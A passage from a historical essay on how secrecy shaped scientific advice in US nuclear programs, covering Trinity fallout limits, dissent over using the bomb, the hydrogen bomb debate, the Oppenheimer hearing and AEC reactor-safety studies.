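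No official had set a limit for this risk. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the odds of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later denied that the physicists had ever worked with such odds, because he considered the reaction impossible. If Buck's account is right, one laboratory head decided what risk of human extinction was acceptable and told nobody outside the project.

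Expertise mattered more here than secrecy. Robert Serber, another theorist, recalled that the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere got into a document that went to Washington, where officials kept noticing it and sending it back to the same few physicists, the only people they could ask. At the Chicago reactor, Fermi could raise the power in small steps and stop. Nobody could test atmospheric ignition that way, so an independent calculation by people with no stake in the bomb would have been more valuable there, but compartmentalization made one hard to get.

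### The warning before Trinity

The plutonium bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction began. The design was so complicated that the laboratory's leaders insisted on a test, which they code-named Trinity. They chose a site in a corner of an Army bombing range in southern New Mexico, about twenty miles from the nearest homes they knew of.

Groves's first questions at a briefing in April 1945 were about the law. He wanted records of earth shock, blast and radiation that would protect the Army against claims. He also wanted secrecy and ruled out any advance warning to ranchers and townspeople. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that published many of the documents, concludes that secrecy was his first priority. He gave the safety precautions some weight because he wanted to avoid lawsuits.

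On May 7 the laboratory rehearsed by blowing up 108 tons of explosives laced with a radioactive solution. Scientists had expected about 10 percent of the radioactivity to stay in the soil near the explosion, but only 2 percent did. In mid-June Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test, of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. They estimated that a person there could receive about 22 roentgens within hours. (The roentgen, or r, measures exposure to X-rays and gamma rays. Several hundred roentgens over the whole body in a short time can kill.) They proposed spreading crushed rock, concrete slurry and oil on the ground to keep the dust down. Hirschfelder recalled that "very few people believed us".

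Louis Hempelmann, who headed the laboratory's medical group, and his deputy, Captain James Nolan, thought serious harm less likely than Hirschfelder and Magee did, but they still wanted plans for an evacuation. In June Nolan took a plan to Groves at Oak Ridge. Groves asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst. By Nolan's account, Groves was angry because trucks and military police in the towns would attract reporters. He approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, intervened. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dealing With Unknown Risks* (2021), Groves also told the governor of New Mexico that an evacuation might be necessary.

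Oppenheimer was more confident than the doctors, and about three weeks before the test he wrote that no community would receive a serious dose even under the most extreme assumptions. The doctors' warning had still changed the plans. Army agents mapped every household they could find within forty miles, and the medical group organized teams to follow the cloud by car.

### How much radiation residents could receive

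The doctors set several limits in a few weeks, for different people and different periods. Later accounts sometimes mix them up.

| Limit | Who it applied to | Compared with the everyday limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 r a day | Los Alamos workers in normal work | |
| 5 r at one exposure | People taking part in the test | 50 times one day's limit |
| 60–100 r in total | Residents, as the point for considering evacuation | 600 to 1,000 times one day's limit |
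| 75 r over two weeks, with a peak of 15 r an hour | Residents, from July 14 | 54 times a worker's limit for two weeks |

Oppenheimer approved the threshold of 60 to 100 r on July 10, after meeting with Warren, Hempelmann, Nolan and the physicist Victor Weisskopf. The National Security Archive calls this some 50 times the daily limit of 0.1 r, but it is 600 to 1,000 times that limit. A ratio of about 50 would be about right for a two-week period, in which a worker could receive 1.4 r, because the threshold is 43 to 71 times that amount.

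The limits allowed residents who knew nothing of the test to receive far more radiation than the scientists who had chosen to take part. The 5 r limit for participants included the words "of his own will", and a scientist could leave a contaminated area when his meter reading got too high. Moving a town would have exposed the secret. Hempelmann and Nolan had assured Bainbridge that 68 r over two weeks would cause no permanent injury. They were concerned with immediate sickness and gave little thought to cancer decades later. The limits also covered only radiation from outside the body, not from dust that people might breathe in or swallow.

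According to a log in the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's 1947 compilation, Warren had to give final clearance for all the medical plans, and Joseph Hoffman, the physicist who led the monitoring teams, was the only person who could order an evacuation. Neither man had authority over the test itself. In 1966 an interviewer asked Hempelmann whether the doctors could have delayed it by citing serious health risks. "No," he said. "We couldn't have stopped it in any possible way."

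The schedule also limited the doctors. Nolan's plan assumed a wind that would carry the cloud away from the towns, but at the end of June the doctors learned that they could not count on waiting for one. President Harry Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany, and Groves wanted him to know the test result before the meeting. The meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, preferred a date between July 18 and 21, but Groves kept the test on July 16.

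The Army prepared a cover story that an ammunition dump had exploded. If it had to evacuate residents, it would add that the dump had contained gas shells and that people had to leave for 24 hours. This story would have moved residents out of danger but kept them from learning that they had been near radiation or that they should not drink the water when they came home. Near the site, 144 soldiers waited with 140 vehicles and enough supplies to shelter 450 people for two days.

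### July 16 and the families on no map

Groves and Oppenheimer put off the test by an hour and a half because rain had fallen in the night, and more rain could have washed the radioactive dust down onto a small area. Carr points out that the delay traded some secrecy for safety, since more people would be awake to see the flash. The bomb exploded shortly before 5:30 a.m. with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT, more than the 5,000 to 10,000 tons the laboratory's theorists had predicted.

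The cloud split into parts that moved in different directions, and most of the fallout came down to the northeast. At 8:30 Magee measured about 20 r an hour in a canyon some twenty miles from the explosion, above the limit of 15. Near the hamlet of Bingham another team found 6.5 r an hour and drove to tell Hoffman in person. Radios failed repeatedly, and some monitors traveled beyond radio range of the base camp. Hoffman projected doses at 90 percent of the limit, but the highest readings came from places his map showed as empty. He ordered no evacuation and released the soldiers at 1 p.m. That afternoon the meter at Carrizozo, a larger town to the east, went off its scale. Officials considered evacuating it too, but the readings soon fell.

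The next day Hempelmann and a colleague visited the canyon. About a mile from the highest reading they found an adobe house, hidden from the road, where an elderly couple named Ratliff lived with their grandson. The Army's survey had missed them and their neighbors, the Wilsons. The doctors decided the radiation had dropped too far to justify moving the family. Hempelmann later estimated the Ratliffs had received 47 r in two weeks, about 33 times what a worker was allowed to receive but below the 75 r at which the plan called for action. No monitor had measured the radiation at their house on the day of the test.

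CDC's historians criticize the decision more sharply than Carr does. They note that monitors found levels above the limits while vehicles, supplies and a cover story were ready, and they blame secrecy and the fear of legal claims. Carr stresses that the Ratliff family's dose stayed within the limit and says it is impressive that the test was as safe as it was, given the pressures. Both are right about the numbers, because the excess was in the canyon and, by Hempelmann's estimate, did not extend to the house. But his estimate left out anything the family drank. They collected their drinking water from the roof, and rain fell on the night after the test. Over the next two years officials visited the ranch at least seven times under a pretext, and they never told the Ratliffs why, even after the bombing of Japan had made the project public.

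The claims officer had asked for evidence that would stand up in court, so Hempelmann told the monitors to sign and keep their handwritten notes, and told Hoffman that he would be the chief witness. Hoffman was never called to testify in such a case. "They couldn't prove it and we couldn't prove it", Hempelmann said in 1986 of the people who had probably received too much radiation. "So we just assumed we got away with it." When the state alone holds the measurements, fear of a lawsuit gives it a reason both to take careful notes and to withhold them.

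Warren reported to Groves on July 21 that no house his staff had checked had received a dangerous amount of dust, but that the dust had been a potentially grave hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any future test take place where nobody lived within 150 miles. He was blunter the next day in a private letter to Nolan, writing "Boy what a narrow escape" and adding that the steady wind called for in the original plan would have caused many deaths. His official advice influenced later testing. The next American nuclear tests, in 1946, took place in the Pacific, after the Navy had moved the inhabitants of Bikini Atoll off their island.

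Researchers took decades to estimate the harm from the fallout. Cattle had burns and lost hair, and the Army bought 75 of them. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed the area from 1948 with government money, partly to prepare for legal claims and partly to learn how fallout would affect land in a war. In 1951 they warned of "potential long term insidious hazards", but few people read their reports. A CDC study finished in 2010 found that nobody had estimated the doses from contaminated food, water and air. The National Cancer Institute did so in 2020. It estimated that fallout could account for 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 percent of all their cancers. It stressed that the uncertainty was too great for firm figures. Congress voted in 1990 to compensate people exposed to fallout, but did not include New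 Mexico until 2025.

### The question of use

The doctors at Trinity had argued about how to conduct a test. Most of the reactor work at Chicago was over by 1945, so scientists there had time to ask whether the United States should drop the bomb on a city. Franck had foreseen the question, and when he joined the laboratory in 1942, he got Compton to promise that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level.

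In June 1945 James Franck chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Its Franck Report, dated June 11, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on atomic weapons for long, because the basic science was widely known. The report also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. It proposed showing the bomb first to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

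Franck and Compton took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, so they left it with an aide. Compton added a note that the report failed to mention the lives that the bomb might save. There is no good evidence that Stimson read it, but the Interim Committee did consider its main proposal, a demonstration of the bomb. Stimson had set up this committee of officials and science administrators, including Bush and Conant, to advise on atomic policy. On June 1 it had recommended using the bomb without warning. It now asked its scientific panel whether a demonstration could work. The panel's members were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory.

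On June 16 the four replied that their colleagues disagreed, but that they could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and they said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The committee kept to its recommendation. The objection then gained a supporter inside the government when Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, dissented and asked that Japan be given a few days' warning.

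This favors the view that officials heard the scientists and overruled them, but the panel had little information on which to base its judgment. Oppenheimer recalled in 1954 that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had thought an invasion was inevitable because officials told them so. Because of compartmentalization, the four best-informed physicists in the country depended on the Army for the premise of their answer, and the Chicago scientists did not know the military plans they were trying to change.

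Szilard tried to go around the Army. In May 1945 he and two colleagues asked to see Truman, whose staff sent them to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state. They did not persuade Byrnes. Groves knew of the visit, and on May 31 he complained to the Interim Committee about scientists "of doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty". In 1942 he had drafted a request to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but Stimson refused.

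In July Szilard wrote a petition to the president. Its final version asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists at Chicago signed it. Szilard had also asked Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Teller did not, and Oppenheimer objected to circulating the petition there. Szilard agreed to send it through official channels, partly to protect the signers from a charge of breaking secrecy. He gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy on July 24. It reached Groves the next day, when the order to bomb Japan went out. Groves held it until August 1 and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an aide filed it. Truman, who was still abroad, almost certainly never saw it.

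The petition is the clearest case of secrecy stopping a dissent, because the only lawful way to send it was through the officer whose program it opposed. The delay may not have changed anything, though. The panel and the committee had already rejected a milder proposal, and the scientists disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 scientists at Chicago that July, 46 percent chose a military demonstration in Japan before full use of the weapon, 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted the weapon used in whatever way was most effective militarily. The first option was worded so loosely that some who chose it may have meant an attack on a city.

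Secrecy did more to decide who could take part in the argument. Most of the project's employees did not know what they were making. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. When Szilard asked to publish his petition after Hiroshima, the Army classified it and warned him against releasing it. It stayed secret for more than a decade.

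## Advice on the hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1946–1954

In August 1946 Congress ended the Army's control of atomic research. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had lobbied for this, because the War Department's bill would have let serving officers run the program. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The AEC later regulated civilian reactors too, but at first it worked mainly on weapons. It could make them only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

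Two committees advised the commissioners, but only the military one had a right to appeal their decisions. The president also appointed the nine civilians on the General Advisory Committee, which advised on scientific and technical matters. The Military Liaison Committee consisted of officers, whom the commissioners had to keep fully informed about anything related to weapons. If the officers objected to a decision, they could take it to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take it to the president.

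The Act also made some information secret automatically. Under the executive orders on classification, information is secret only if an official decides it is. "Restricted data", by contrast, meant "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing a government document, would have produced restricted data. If he passed it on with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation, he faced up to ten years in prison.

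Before a contractor's employee could see restricted data, the FBI had to report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC had to find that access would not endanger national security.

### Who ran Los Alamos

The AEC took over the Army's laboratories and contracts at the start of 1947. Los Alamos became the best-known government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, a type that the government owns and funds but a university or company runs under contract. The University of California considered giving up the work after the war but ran the laboratory alone until 2006.

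| | Arrangement at Los Alamos |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The AEC owned the site, the equipment and all fissionable material |
| Money | The AEC reimbursed the university's costs |
| Staff | The university employed them, but the AEC decided who could see restricted data |
| Liability | The government covered the university's losses, as it had in the war |
| Safety rules | The AEC set them and the laboratory carried them out |

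The Act was stricter about production than about research. Contractors that made fissionable material in the AEC's plants had to obey all the agency's safety rules and accept frequent inspection. In research contracts, the AEC could choose which safety terms to include. The university had little money at stake in an accident and no right to overrule the AEC on precautions. In practice, the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, and his staff made many of the technical decisions because they knew the weapons best.

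### The advice of October 1949

On September 23, 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, urged his colleagues to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super. In this design, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Edward Teller had worked on the idea since 1942. He and Ernest Lawrence now pressed for a crash program.

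The commissioners asked the General Advisory Committee for advice, and it met on October 29 and 30 with Oppenheimer as chairman. Eight of the nine members attended, including Conant, Fermi and Rabi. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority effort to build the hydrogen bomb.

In its report to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. But the members warned that nobody could be sure without building and exploding one, so it was impossible to explore the weapon first and decide later whether to develop it. Once it worked, only the size of the plane or ship carrying it would limit its power, because deuterium was cheap.

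The hydrogen bomb under discussion, known as the Super, would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. The committee therefore doubted that the Super would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. In the same report, it asked for more fissionable material and more work on battlefield weapons, so it was not against nuclear arms in general.

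Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide", that the existing stockpile was enough to answer a Soviet Super, and that the United States could set an example by holding back. They conceded that the Russians might build one anyway. Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and they thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

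The commissioners normally decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Defense Department, but they considered this one too important and referred the decision to Truman on November 9, with the committee's advice attached. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) records a three-to-two vote, with Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposing development for the time being. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

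### The case for building it

Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued from the limits of each agency's competence as well as from the Soviet threat. He thought the AEC could say whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible, how long it would take and what materials it would use up, but that its military value was a matter for the Defense Department and the diplomatic effects of renouncing it were a matter for the State Department. On this view, Oppenheimer's committee had gone well beyond its task of giving scientific and technical advice. The objection has some force, since Oppenheimer and Fermi had themselves disclaimed political and military expertise in 1945. But nobody could separate the technical question from the political one as neatly as Strauss proposed, because the only way to learn whether a hydrogen bomb worked was to make one.

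Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told Truman that the General Advisory Committee's case against the Super contradicted itself. If the Super did no more than existing bombs could do, he argued, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was a wholly new order of destruction, its military value could not be in doubt. He saw no moral difference between one bomb that burned 1,000 square miles and 143 smaller ones that did the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), in *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development of the Thermonuclear Weapon*, called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" and said that military needs "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections.

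The two sides also disagreed about how badly the Super would contaminate the atmosphere. The commissioners warned Truman that perhaps ten Supers might pollute it to a dangerous extent, and said they hoped to know more soon. Sixteen days later, Strauss wrote that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds. McMahon had heard that the contamination would only be similar to that from ordinary bombs. Nobody outside the secret program could check these estimates. The Bravo test at Bikini on March 1, 1954, confirmed the committee's earlier warning of "very grave contamination problems" in the area of an explosion. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

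### A secret debate and a short meeting

The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. The commissioners agreed that public discussion was necessary. McMahon, on the other side of the debate, wanted Truman to explain the Super to the United Nations. The Joint Chiefs wanted every decision about it to remain a military secret of the highest classification, and Truman sided with them. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, everyone in the debate accepted his insistence on hiding even the existence of the question.

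Secrecy kept the public, the press, most of Congress and nearly all scientists out of the debate over the Super. It also limited what the participants knew. The committee's argument that the Super was unnecessary rested on the size of the American atomic stockpile, but George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser on the subject, never knew or asked how many atomic bombs the United States had.

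The secret lasted only a few weeks. In November Senator Edwin Johnson let it slip on television, and newspapers picked it up, as Wellerstein (2021) recounts in *The leak that brought the H bomb debate out of the cold*. The leak did not help the opponents much. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, said publicly that the bomb should be built, and Time reported that the people advising Truman from outside were remarkably united in wanting it. The committee's reasons for opposing the bomb were still secret, so the public did not hear the best-informed case against it.

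Truman had asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him jointly. Johnson bypassed the other two and sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation to the president. Truman had already decided when the three men met him on January 31, 1950, and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press's blog. That day Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the Super. Truman (1950) also wrote to Lilienthal that the AEC and the Defense Department would jointly set the scale and pace of the effort, and that officials were to release nothing more about it without presidential approval.

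Acheson asked Oppenheimer and Conant not to resign or speak out, and they did neither. That spring the AEC had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who said he had used only published facts. In March, after Truman had already decided about the hydrogen bomb, Robert Bacher, who had been the first scientist on the AEC, told an audience in Los Angeles that citizens needed information to make an intelligent decision. The journalist William Laurence quoted the talk in *The Hell Bomb*.

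The advisers could influence the decision but could not stop the work. Eight members of the committee and three of the five commissioners advised against the bomb, and the president overruled them, as the Act allowed. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, he could overrule them because he had another source of advice, the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs could not judge the physics as well as Oppenheimer could, but both sides agreed that the odds of success were better than even. The remaining dispute was about what the bomb was for.

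Historians still disagree about who was right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York judged the committee's advice basically correct and argued that the United States could have waited without serious risk because its fission bombs were already so powerful. Sakharov, who was working on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have gone ahead anyway and would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account makes the majority's hope of leading by example less plausible, but it does not refute York, who argued that the United States would not have been in serious danger even if the Soviet Union had built the bomb first.

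### A second weapons laboratory

The design the committee had studied probably would not have worked. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, and Oppenheimer and most of his colleagues then supported the work. Oppenheimer later called the new idea "technically so sweet". The first full test of the new design, in November 1952, destroyed a Pacific island.

Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow. He had left it in 1951 and wanted a rival laboratory. The General Advisory Committee repeatedly advised against one, arguing that it would draw scarce talent away from Los Alamos. But the Air Force was prepared to set up its own, and the Defense Department kept pressing for more. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* (1952), William Foster, then acting secretary of defense, asked for a new high-level review of the whole effort. The AEC gave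 in that summer, and the new laboratory opened in September at Livermore, California, as a branch of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. The University of California ran both Livermore and Los Alamos, so the government had two sets of weapon designers but a single contractor. York, then thirty, was Livermore's first director.

Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, but the laboratory gave officials a second source of expertise. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the official has a 20 percent chance of learning enough alone and one laboratory has a 70 percent chance, so there is a 24 percent chance that neither knows enough. Adding a second, equally good laboratory that works independently lowers the chance that none of the three knows enough to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7 percent. Officials can also choose the laboratory whose aims are closer to their own, so neither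 laboratory can count on its knowledge to get its way.

A second opinion is most useful when the two advisers want different things, but both laboratories depended on weapons work. They could catch each other's technical mistakes, but neither had much reason to tell the government to build fewer kinds of bomb. In 1957, when President Dwight Eisenhower was considering a test ban, Teller and Lawrence told him that continued testing would produce a "clean" bomb with little fallout. Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write against this American clean-bomb project.

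### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained an AEC consultant with a clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, formerly the chief aide to McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Just before Christmas, Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, told Oppenheimer he could resign or face charges, and Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

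Most of the charges concerned the years before 1947. They covered Oppenheimer's gifts to Communist causes, his Communist friends and relatives, and a false story he told Army security officers in 1943. He had made it up to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

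A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise a doubt about his future advice. On June 29 the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. Their majority opinion avoided the hydrogen bomb and relied on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his associations. His consultant contract expired the next day.

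The AEC had a real case against Oppenheimer. The Act required it to judge character and associations as well as loyalty, and Oppenheimer admitted under oath that he had lied to security officers. He had also visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953. An unknown engineer with the same record would probably have lost his clearance with little controversy. Oppenheimer was also not always candid at the hearing. Extracts in Time's *National Affairs* show that when the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked whether he had opposed only a crash program, he had to concede that the statement he signed in 1949 opposed the program itself. He had testified that the committee was surprisingly unanimous, but Seaborg had written to him before the meeting that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. Some still defend the revocation, as The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation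 of J. Robert Oppenheimer* does.

But the government had known nearly all of the older facts for years. Groves had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, and the AEC had reviewed his file and cleared him again in 1947. The main change since then was his unwelcome advice. The procedure was also unfair. The board studied the FBI's file before the hearing, while Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave when secrets came up. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) presents the case as the revenge of Strauss and Teller. Oppenheimer was a victim of the security system, but he had also assisted it. The New York Review of Books notes that he had earlier told security officials which physicists might be Communists.

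Rabi made the simplest objection when he testified that Oppenheimer was a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy ..." (edited transcript in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The AEC could have let the contract run out and ignored him in the meantime. The best answer to Rabi is that other agencies also used Oppenheimer as an adviser and could have kept showing him secrets as long as he had a clearance. This also meant that the AEC, by withdrawing one clearance, cut him off from every part of the government that might have wanted his advice. He could still speak in public, but he could no longer see the facts he would have needed to challenge an official claim.

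In December 2022 the Energy Department, the AEC's successor, vacated the decision. Granholm (2022) said in her *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* that the AEC had used a flawed process that broke its own rules. Her order did not decide whether Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance. He had died in 1967, so it came too late to benefit him or anyone he might have advised.

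### Whether military money redirected physics

Few physicists faced a hearing, but most academic physicists depended on the same patrons. The historian Paul Forman traced their funding in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987). Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, told his students that by Forman's count, funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about fifteen years from the eve of the war. In 1949, defense-related agencies, including the AEC, supplied 96 percent of the money for academic research in basic physics. By 1954 their share was 98 percent, although Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

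Forman concluded that physicists had only an "illusion of autonomy". They chose their own problems, but the military's interests determined which problems came with money, equipment and students, so physics drifted toward devices and techniques. Daniel Kevles, in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), agreed that the defense agencies were the main patrons but disputed that they had led physics astray. Particle physics, which had little military use, flourished alongside electronics. According to Wang's *The Politics of Big Science in the Cold War* (1995), Kevles saw a diversification that most physicists welcomed, especially after the Korean War began.

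The two historians agree on most of the facts. Forman's charge of distortion depends on what physicists would have studied with other funding, which nobody can observe. Later research supports each of them in part. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (Bromberg, 2006) examined quantum electronics and quantum optics, Forman's best examples, and found that the scientists who built military devices were also working on fundamental questions. In Forman's favor, Benjamin Wilson argued in 2015 that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics, as Physics Today's *Cold War Science* reports.

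Wang's own case, the two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford that became SLAC, shows how much money physicists could get without promising practical benefits. Their 1957 proposal asked for $78 million to build the machine and $14 million a year to run it, and justified it almost entirely by its value to physics. James Fisk, a former research director of the AEC, recommended it to the White House. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, says that in 1947 he had warned the agency to support basic research only with great caution. The physicists applied to three agencies and privately preferred the Navy's research office, which tended to leave universities alone. But the AEC dominated the field and would not share the project. It offered to pay the full cost if it could keep tight control of the spending, and Stanford accepted with some revisions.

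## Reactor and radiation research inside the Atomic Energy Commission, 1957–1974

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) counts about 7,200 AEC employees in 1969 and about 125,000 people who worked for its contractors. The AEC used contractors for its safety research too, so the scientists who studied reactor accidents and radiation often worked at laboratories whose funding the agency could cut. Walker wrote this history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, but he says the NRC left him free to reach his own conclusions.

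The AEC's two duties conflicted early. In 1956 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who reviewed reactor plans, had doubts about Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC withheld the committee's report from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and from the governor of Michigan (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). Strauss, the AEC's chairman, attended the groundbreaking while the agency was still reviewing the application. In 1966 loose pieces of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor, and some of its fuel melted.

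### The accident study and the limit on liability

Companies hesitated to build reactors because private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from an accident. In 1957 Brookhaven, an AEC laboratory on Long Island, estimated how bad an accident could be. Its study, WASH-740, assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, which is small by later standards. In its worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage outside the plant.

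That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act with little debate. The government promised to pay up to $500 million on top of private insurance, for a total of $560 million, and plant owners paid an annual fee toward the program. The total was 8 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Anyone with losses beyond that limit would have to appeal to Congress, and even claims within it required proof of negligence or fault under state law. Like Du Pont's wartime indemnity, the act moved private companies' risk to the government, but it left losses above the limit with the plant's neighbors, who had no say in the terms.

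The act covered only reactors licensed within ten years. In 1964, as the AEC prepared to ask for an extension, Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee casually asked it to update the Brookhaven study first. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a committee of officials to guide the work. Reactors had become much larger since 1957, but some committee members expected milder results because engineers had also learned a good deal about reactors. For a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the Brookhaven team assumed that every safety system failed and that the containment building, the shell around the reactor, had a large hole in it. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave out casualties, but it still projected $17 billion in damage and contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers.

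The AEC had to describe an accident severe enough to justify the indemnity without alarming the public. Officials hoped that a low probability would offset the damage figures. The Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. If the chance were 1 in 500, the probability of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5 percent. A record that short could not support a lower limit at the same confidence. Beck's draft also cited expert judgment that the chance might be as low as one in a billion, two million times lower than the contractor's limit.

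Beck showed the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, whose members wanted the results kept from the public. One of the five commissioners, John Palfrey, at first argued for publication. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities, so it would be asking city residents to live with a risk that it considered too large for the companies that made and ran the reactors. He later gave way. In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but gave no figure. Holifield had approved a draft of the letter. Congress extended the act that year. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for the new study, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The drafts became public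 in 1973.

Walker concludes that withholding the drafts deprived scientists of no vital insight, because the drafts mainly confirmed that a larger reactor could do more harm if all its safety systems failed. But people living near a planned reactor could have used Brookhaven's unpublished projection of $17 billion in damage. The fund that Congress renewed would have covered about 3 percent of that amount. Unlike those residents, the industry's committee had read the drafts and questioned the scientists.

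### Gofman and Tamplin

In 1963 the AEC set up a program at the Livermore weapons laboratory to study the effects of fallout and other radioactive releases. Its director was John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had studied under Glenn Seaborg, by then the AEC's chairman. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of its groups. The University of California employed both men, and the AEC paid for their work.

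Their dispute with the AEC grew out of a 1969 claim by the physicist Ernest Sternglass that fallout from nuclear tests had killed some 375,000 American infants. Tamplin answered that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect of fallout at least a hundredfold, but he estimated that it could have caused as many as 4,000 infant and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, who headed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, wanted him to publish the rebuttal widely and send his own estimate to a specialist journal. Tamplin refused, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed both the rebuttal and the estimate in December.

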